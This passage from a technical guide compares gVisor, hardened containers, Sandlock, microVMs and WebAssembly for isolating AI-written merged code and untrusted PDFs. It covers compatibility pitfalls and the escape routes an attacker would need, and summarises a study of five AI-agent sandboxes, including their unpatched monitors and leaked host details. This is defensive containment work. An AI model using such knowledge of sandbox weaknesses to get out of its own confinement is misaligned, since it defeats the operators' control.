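An option in the server's gVisor configuration applies to every sandbox that uses that configuration. To limit the option to the one service that needs it, the company can create a second configuration and a second RuntimeClass, perhaps called "gvisor-iouring". The admission rule must then also accept that name, but only for that service.

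Exempting the thumbnail service from the sandbox by running it in an ordinary container is the quickest way to run version 4.3 unchanged. It is also the worst choice for this service, because the library that needs the exemption also decodes strangers' PDFs.

### How one exemption affects the other services

Exempting a service also puts the other services on its server at risk. Suppose a server runs twenty services, and attackers take over each one once and attack the host kernel from there. If gVisor fails to stop 5% of these attacks, as in the earlier example, the expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If one service runs in an ordinary container that stops none of them, the expected number nearly doubles, to 19 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.95.

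gVisor can't protect the other nineteen services once an attacker controls the host, so exempt services should run on separate servers, away from anything valuable. A tight seccomp filter helps too, and a microVM may run the program unchanged with more protection than an ordinary container. The company should try the service in gVisor again before it renews an exemption, because the missing feature may have arrived in the meantime.

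### Differences that can damage data

Some calls report success in gVisor without doing everything they do on Linux. The most worrying is msync. A program can treat a file as part of its memory, change it there, and call msync to make sure the changes are on disk. According to gVisor's documentation, the call doesn't guarantee this. If the server loses power at the wrong moment, a program could lose a record it has already confirmed to a customer. Ordinary tests won't reveal the problem, because the data looks correct until the power fails. Programs that use fsync, the more common call for saving a file to disk, are safer, since the documentation lists fsync as fully supported.

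Locks can also behave differently. When a process crashes while holding a certain kind of shared lock, Linux notifies the next process waiting for it, which can then check the half-finished data and continue. gVisor doesn't support this, so the next process may wait forever. If the thumbnail service used such a lock between two of its processes, one crash on a bad PDF could stop all thumbnails until someone restarted the service.

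Programs that rely on Linux's file-change notifications can miss changes in gVisor, which sends notifications only for changes made inside the sandbox. If a program outside the sandbox puts PDFs into a shared folder, a service that waits for notifications won't process them. The service can avoid this by checking the folder every few seconds.

Programs call mlock to keep passwords and other sensitive data from being written to disk when the server runs short of memory. The call has no real effect in gVisor, so the operator should turn off swap, the disk space where Linux would write this data.

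Other differences only waste resources. Tan and colleagues found that tmux, a terminal program, used 96.6% of a processor core in gVisor and almost nothing in an ordinary container. gVisor changed a value that Linux leaves unchanged, which caused an endless loop in tmux. The program still worked, so a test that checked only its output would have passed. The engineers have since fixed this bug.

The company can find such differences before customers do by processing a few thousand sample PDFs both ways and comparing the pictures, database entries and processor time. It should also kill the service in the middle of a job and check that it recovers. Engineers can search the system call log for successful msync calls, then check whether the program relies on them to save data the company must not lose.

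## How gVisor compares with containers, microVMs and WebAssembly

If a service doesn't work in gVisor or runs too slowly there, the company can try another kind of sandbox. A good way to compare sandboxes is by which code has to fail before an attacker who controls the thumbnail service can take over the host.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by whether the isolation boundary lies in a kernel shared with the host, a programming language's runtime, or a virtual machine with a separate kernel. gVisor doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it gives the program a separate kernel without needing a virtual machine. *Your AI agent will run untrusted code*, Pillar Security's review of 14 sandboxes for coding agents, puts gVisor in its own category.

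| Approach | Code that must fail | Hardware | Existing Linux programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened container | The host kernel, behind any call the filter permits | Any Linux server | Nearly all run |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the host kernel behind a call the Sentry may make | Most Linux servers | Most run |
| MicroVM | The host kernel code that serves the virtual machine, or the virtual machine monitor and then the host kernel | A physical server, or nested virtualization | Nearly all run |
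| WebAssembly or V8 isolate | The language runtime, then whatever confines its process | Any server | Only those built for it |

A flaw in the software around a sandbox can open a shorter route than these main ones, as the September 2026 flaw in gVisor's Gofer did.

### Hardened containers

A hardened container still shares the host's kernel, but the operator limits how much of it the program can use. The operator usually removes special privileges, runs the program as an ordinary user and applies a seccomp filter. Docker's default filter is loose. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 361 system calls that it permitted unconditionally in version 29.5.2, the current version in May 2026. A filter written for the thumbnail service could be much tighter but would need regular maintenance.

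A seccomp filter also can't tell which file a program is trying to open, because the call contains only the memory address of the file's name. Landlock, a newer Linux feature, doesn't have this limitation because the kernel enforces its rules after identifying the file. A program can use Landlock without administrator rights to permanently give up access to files and network ports.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, combine the two features in a sandbox for code that agents run on developers' machines. Landlock and seccomp enforce the rules that are known in advance. For decisions that depend on what the program does, such as which server it contacts, Sandlock uses a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox:

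1. The program asks to connect to a server. The host kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the address out of the program's memory and checks the copy.
3. If the rules permit the address, the supervisor duplicates the program's network socket and makes the connection itself, using the copy.
4. The kernel never carries out the program's original call.

This avoids the weakness of ptrace sandboxes, in which a second thread can change an argument after the sandbox checks it. But the connection still goes through the host kernel's ordinary network code, whereas gVisor would use its own netstack. A flaw in the host's code could give an attacker control of the whole server. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model.

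In return, Sandlock adds very little overhead. It added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start and ran Redis at full speed in Wang and Zheng's tests, while gVisor took more than ten times as long in the Redis test described earlier. Sandlock can also filter individual web requests, so the company could let a service read from GitHub's API but not upload to it, which would close one of the leaks in an ordinary egress allowlist. Filtering encrypted requests requires the program to trust a certificate that belongs to the sandbox.

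Sandlock only starts on Linux 6.12 or later. Its memory limit is weaker than a container's because its supervisor counts the memory a program requests and can miss some kinds of growth. Wang and Zheng recommend using cgroups, as ordinary containers do, against programs that deliberately try to exhaust the machine's resources.

### MicroVMs

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own guest kernel and few virtual devices. If the thumbnail service ran in one, reading a PDF would work like this:

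1. The guest kernel, normally a real copy of Linux, handles the service's system call.
2. If the PDF isn't in the guest's memory yet, the guest kernel requests it from a virtual disk.
3. The virtual machine monitor reads the data from the host file that serves as the disk.
4. The monitor copies the data into the guest's memory, and the guest kernel passes it to the service.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, they also need a flaw in the monitor or in the host kernel code that serves the virtual machine. That code includes KVM and ordinary networking code, where The Hacker News locates the flaw that exposed host memory in Vercel's sandboxes. Vercel (2026) describes a sandbox service designed on the assumption that hostile code already has full control of the guest kernel, so its security depends on the layers beneath that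 kernel.

Amazon developed Firecracker, the best-known monitor for microVMs, and uses it to run customers' programs in Lambda and Fargate. Cloud Hypervisor is a similar monitor that supports more devices. Kata Containers is a container runtime that starts each Kubernetes pod in its own virtual machine and can use either monitor. Kata would be the closest substitute for gVisor because the company could select it by changing the pod's RuntimeClass.

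The microVM's main advantage for merged code is compatibility. The call that broke the damaged-PDF repair in gVisor would work in a microVM, because the guest kernel is Linux. But the company would have to keep the guest kernel up to date as well as the host's.

It can also remove parts of the guest kernel that the service doesn't need. E2B, which sells microVM sandboxes, gives an example in *Not affected by Copy Fail*. Copy Fail was a 2026 flaw in a part of Linux's cryptography code that few programs use, and E2B had left that part out of its guest kernel. An ordinary container would have exposed the host's copy of the code unless a filter blocked it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov judge that flaws of this type mostly don't apply to gVisor either, because the Sentry doesn't forward the relevant requests.

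MicroVMs need access to a processor's virtualization features. Vercel rents whole physical machines from Amazon for this reason. On ordinary rented servers, it would need nested virtualization, which has the drawbacks already described for gVisor's KVM platform.

Neither gVisor nor a microVM restricts what the service may do with its network access and passwords. Vercel warns that an attacker doesn't have to escape the virtual machine if the operator has overlooked one network path. Vercel therefore enforces network rules on the host, where the guest can't change them. It can also add passwords to outgoing requests on the host, so the passwords never enter the microVM.

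### WebAssembly and V8 isolates

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. A developer can compile the image library to WebAssembly instead of the processor's own instructions, and a program called a runtime then translates the result and runs it.

The compiled library, called a module, gets its own block of memory, and its addresses are offsets from the start of that block. The runtime either checks each access or arranges the surrounding memory so that an address outside the block causes an error. A crafted PDF could still make the library overwrite one picture with another, but it couldn't make the library overwrite the memory of the program that uses it.

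A module also cannot make system calls. It can only call functions that the surrounding program provides. The thumbnail service could provide just two, one that supplies the PDF and one that accepts the finished picture. Hostile code in the image library then could not open a file, contact a server or read the database password from the service's memory. These permissions are narrower than those gVisor gives the whole service, and the arrangement resembles the split into a converter and a recorder without needing a second pod.

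V8 isolates apply a similar idea to JavaScript. V8 is the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and an isolate is a separate copy of its working state, with its own memory. One process can hold many isolates, each running a different customer's code.

With either method, an attacker can escape only if the runtime fails. The runtime is a complicated program that generates machine code, and one wrong memory check can let a module out. The Wasmtime flaw that Yang and colleagues used to test AI reviewers shows that these runtimes do have bugs. An attacker who escapes has the same access as the runtime's process. If that process runs in an ordinary container, the next barrier is the host kernel, so a company that runs hostile modules should put the runtime inside gVisor or a microVM.

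The functions that the surrounding program gives a WebAssembly module need equal care. If the thumbnail service offered a function that opens any file by name, the module could read every customer's PDFs without exploiting a flaw in WebAssembly.

Compatibility is the main obstacle to using WebAssembly. Developers have to compile a program for it, and the program may not work if it starts other programs, uses many threads or depends on unusual parts of Linux. Of the 22 sandboxes for AI agents that Prasakis lists, only two use a language runtime, one with WebAssembly and one with V8, probably partly because agents need a shell and ordinary development tools. A merged plug-in that always does the same small job doesn't need these, so WebAssembly may suit merged code better than its rarity among agent sandboxes suggests.

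### Start-up times and memory

Published start-up times disagree about which sandbox is faster. All the figures in the table are approximate and in milliseconds.

| Sandbox | Wang and Zheng, 2026 | Pillar Security |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 | |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 | 150 (E2B) |
| gVisor | 200 | |
| Container | 300 (Docker without administrator rights) | 90 (Daytona) |

A microVM starts three times as fast as a container in Wang and Zheng's comparison, but the container is faster in Pillar Security's. Wang works for the company behind Sandlock. Published startup times for containers, including Moore and Zenla's earlier result for Docker, range from 90 to 572 milliseconds, a bigger spread than the differences between the three kinds of sandbox. Much of the spread probably comes from what each test includes, such as preparing the network or loading a language runtime.

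If the company starts a new converter for each document, it should measure how long its own image takes to start on its own servers. WebAssembly modules and isolates usually start within milliseconds because they don't need a new kernel or even a new process.

The difference in memory use is clearer, because a microVM normally reserves a fixed amount. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the default was about 480 MiB in E2B and 18 GiB in arrakis, a product based on Cloud Hypervisor. The sample configuration for the thumbnail service allows 800 MiB, so E2B's default would be too small. Twenty microVMs of 800 MiB could take up 16,000 MiB on one server, even if only a few were busy.

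Each microVM's guest kernel keeps its own file cache, so twenty microVMs can hold twenty copies of the same data. WebAssembly needs the least memory because a module has no kernel or file cache of its own.

### Five products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's May 2026 study is the closest thing to an independent comparison. They installed five products for running AI-written code on one physical Linux server, with default settings. The study is about code that agents run while they work, but most of its measurements are of the sandbox itself and also apply to merged code.

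The study has six measures:

- how much of the host a sandbox exposes
- how much a program inside can learn about the host
- which extra Linux restrictions an operator can add
- how many flaws are on public record
- how quickly fixes reach the operator
- how thoroughly the developers test for flaws by fuzzing

| Product | Type | Host calls the filter permits | Attack features reachable, out of 14 | Host details leaked, out of 28 checks | Published escape flaws, May 2024 to May 2026 |
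|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 84 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | 55 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| microsandbox | libkrun microVM | No filter | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Daytona | Container | No filter | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor microVM | Filter of unknown size | 12 | 1 | 1 |

(The last column counts flaws in the underlying software, such as Firecracker, and includes flaws that could potentially lead to an escape. For Daytona, that software is runc.)

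**Daytona is a poor stand-in for a hardened container.** The version in the study started its containers in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's seccomp filter and several other protections. A container with the sample configuration's settings would have done better. Prasakis' October 2026 list also includes microVMs among Daytona's products, so the results don't cover everything the company now sells.

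The leaks are mostly harmless by themselves. gVisor revealed the server's total memory and product name, which on a rented server can identify the cloud provider. Daytona revealed much more, including the processor's microcode version and the disks' serial numbers. An attacker could use the microcode version to guess which processor flaws the host still has, and the serial numbers to recognize when two sandboxes are on the same machine.

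### Why a reachable feature may not be exploitable

The study counts an attack feature, such as io_uring, as reachable if a request from a program inside the sandbox can get to the code that handles it. An attacker still needs a flaw in that code that is unpatched in the installed version.

The count also doesn't show which kernel handles a request, which can make a large difference to security. Microsandbox and Daytona both score 11. In Daytona, the host kernel handles the request, so a working attack could take over the server. In microsandbox, the guest kernel usually handles it, and the same attack would give control of one virtual machine.

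arrakis scored worst partly because programs inside it could use KVM themselves, which would let them start a virtual machine within the virtual machine. The researchers confirmed that the device responded but did not try to attack it. This comes from the way arrakis configures its guest, and another product could use Cloud Hypervisor without the same exposure.

### Fixes that never arrive

The study's most practical finding is that sandbox products can be slow to adopt security fixes. The developers of Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor published fixes on the same day as their security announcements. But arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, through 12 newer releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. The self-hosted version of E2B had kept its default Firecracker version for 399 days, leaving a serious flaw unfixed for at least 44 days.

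Daytona is the weakest of the five on most other measures, but it received runc's fixes promptly through Docker. A company choosing a microVM product should therefore check how often the vendor updates the product's virtual machine monitor.

gVisor and the Linux kernel were the only projects with continuous fuzzing that outsiders could follow. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing programs, but their automated checks only compiled the programs and never ran them. One of the 18 covered the virtual disk code, where an outside auditor later found a flaw that could lead to an escape. The researchers found no public fuzzing of Firecracker, though Amazon may well do it privately.

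libkrun, the software under microsandbox, had no published flaws, and the researchers found no fuzzing or academic study of it either. They leave it out of their flaw ranking because nobody may have looked hard.

### Why the study has no overall ranking

Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine the six measures into one score. Operators have different priorities, and a good score for fast updates can't make up for a weak boundary. The measures also rest on different kinds of evidence, from live tests to public records. They had not yet examined how each product handles networks and passwords, and they expect that doing so could reverse a ranking made now.

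They also assume that one company runs untrusted code on its own servers. This fits the thumbnail service well, but the results are a poor guide for a hosting provider that must isolate its customers from each other.

The researchers judge the products on separate questions. In May, only gVisor fully met their standard for resisting escapes, which requires two years without a published escape flaw. The Gofer flaw of September 2026 let attackers run code on the host, so gVisor would no longer pass. The products' flaw counts range from zero to four, so one new flaw can change their order.

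### Is virtualization hardware what makes a sandbox secure?

Many security teams treat the virtual machine as the standard for running hostile code. The best argument for microVMs is that they expose fairly little host software to attack, even if an attacker controls the guest kernel. A microVM's monitor only has to provide a few simple devices, while the Sentry has to implement hundreds of system calls for potentially hostile programs, including complicated ones for files, memory and networking.

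Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measurements partly support this. While running the same data-processing script, Cloud Hypervisor made 8 different host calls, Firecracker made 13 and gVisor's Sentry made 41. Firecracker's filter is also tighter than gVisor's.

gVisor's *Security Model* replies that the hardware isn't what decides how secure a sandbox is. A virtual machine also depends on host software, and some of that software can be more complicated than a simple system call. To make virtual machines faster, for example, Linux can handle some of their network traffic inside the host kernel, where a flaw is especially dangerous. The monitor often runs without a sandbox of its own. And gVisor can use the same hardware through its KVM platform, so the hardware can't be the difference between the two.

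gVisor's developers are judging their own product here, and they have an obvious interest in the answer. The other side has interests too, since E2B and Vercel sell microVM sandboxes and Prasakis built one. It is better to test the claim against cases that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

A microVM's security depends on the ordinary Linux restrictions around its monitor as well as on virtualization hardware. Microsandbox and Firecracker both use that hardware, but microsandbox runs its monitor without a seccomp filter, so an attacker who took over the monitor could try every system call the host offers. With Firecracker, the same attacker could try only 55.

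Firecracker's two recent escape flaws were in a virtual device and in the program that sets up the monitor's environment. Neither came with a demonstration of a full takeover. The host's virtualization code can also fail. Google paid a $250,000 bounty in 2026 for a flaw in KVM that let virtual machines take over their host, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026).

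On Systrap, gVisor doesn't use hardware virtualization, yet it keeps programs away from nearly all the Linux flaws on the project's list. This is evidence against the claim that a sandbox's strength comes from virtualization hardware, because sandboxes without it would then be clearly weaker. Switching to KVM would change how the Sentry receives system calls but not the code that handles them.

gVisor's developers are therefore right that the hardware isn't enough and isn't strictly necessary. This doesn't show that gVisor is as secure as a good microVM. Firecracker exposes a simpler interface to hostile code and permits fewer host calls, which are real advantages that have little to do with the processor. gVisor has the better public record of fuzzing. No published test has measured which of the two a skilled attacker would break first.

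For the thumbnail service, the choice probably depends largely on the company's servers. The company can't use microVMs on rented machines without nested virtualization. On physical machines, a microVM with a filtered monitor and regular updates is at least as reasonable as gVisor, and it runs more programs unchanged.

### Matching the sandbox to the program

The choices below are judgments based on the mechanisms and measurements above, because no study has tried all four approaches on merged services.

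**A database** is rarely AI-written itself, but agents do merge extensions and procedures that run inside it. An attacker who gets into the database already has the customer records, so protecting the host is worth less than it is for the thumbnail service. Databases also read and write files constantly, and some rely on msync, which gVisor doesn't fully support. Running the database on a separate server limits the damage without these problems.

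**A GPU job** is easiest to isolate in a virtual machine that has a whole GPU to itself. NVIDIA's driver then runs in the guest kernel, while gVisor has to forward some requests to the driver in the host kernel. The company can rent a virtual machine with a GPU and run only that job on it.

An agent might write a small plug-in that chooses which page of a PDF to show. The plug-in needs only a list of pages and returns a number, so WebAssembly can block its access to almost everything else.

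| Merged workload | First choice | Reason | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web service that opens strangers' files | gVisor on rented servers | Needs no virtualization hardware and keeps most host kernel code out of reach | Kata Containers on physical servers, especially if the service fails in gVisor |
| Database | Hardened container on its own server | Full speed and normal Linux behavior when saving data | MicroVM, if other services must share the server |
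| GPU job | Virtual machine with its own GPU | Keeps NVIDIA's driver out of the host kernel | gVisor with only the computing features turned on, on a separate server |
| Small plug-in | WebAssembly, with the runtime inside gVisor | Starts quickly and can use only the functions it receives | V8 isolate for JavaScript, also inside gVisor |
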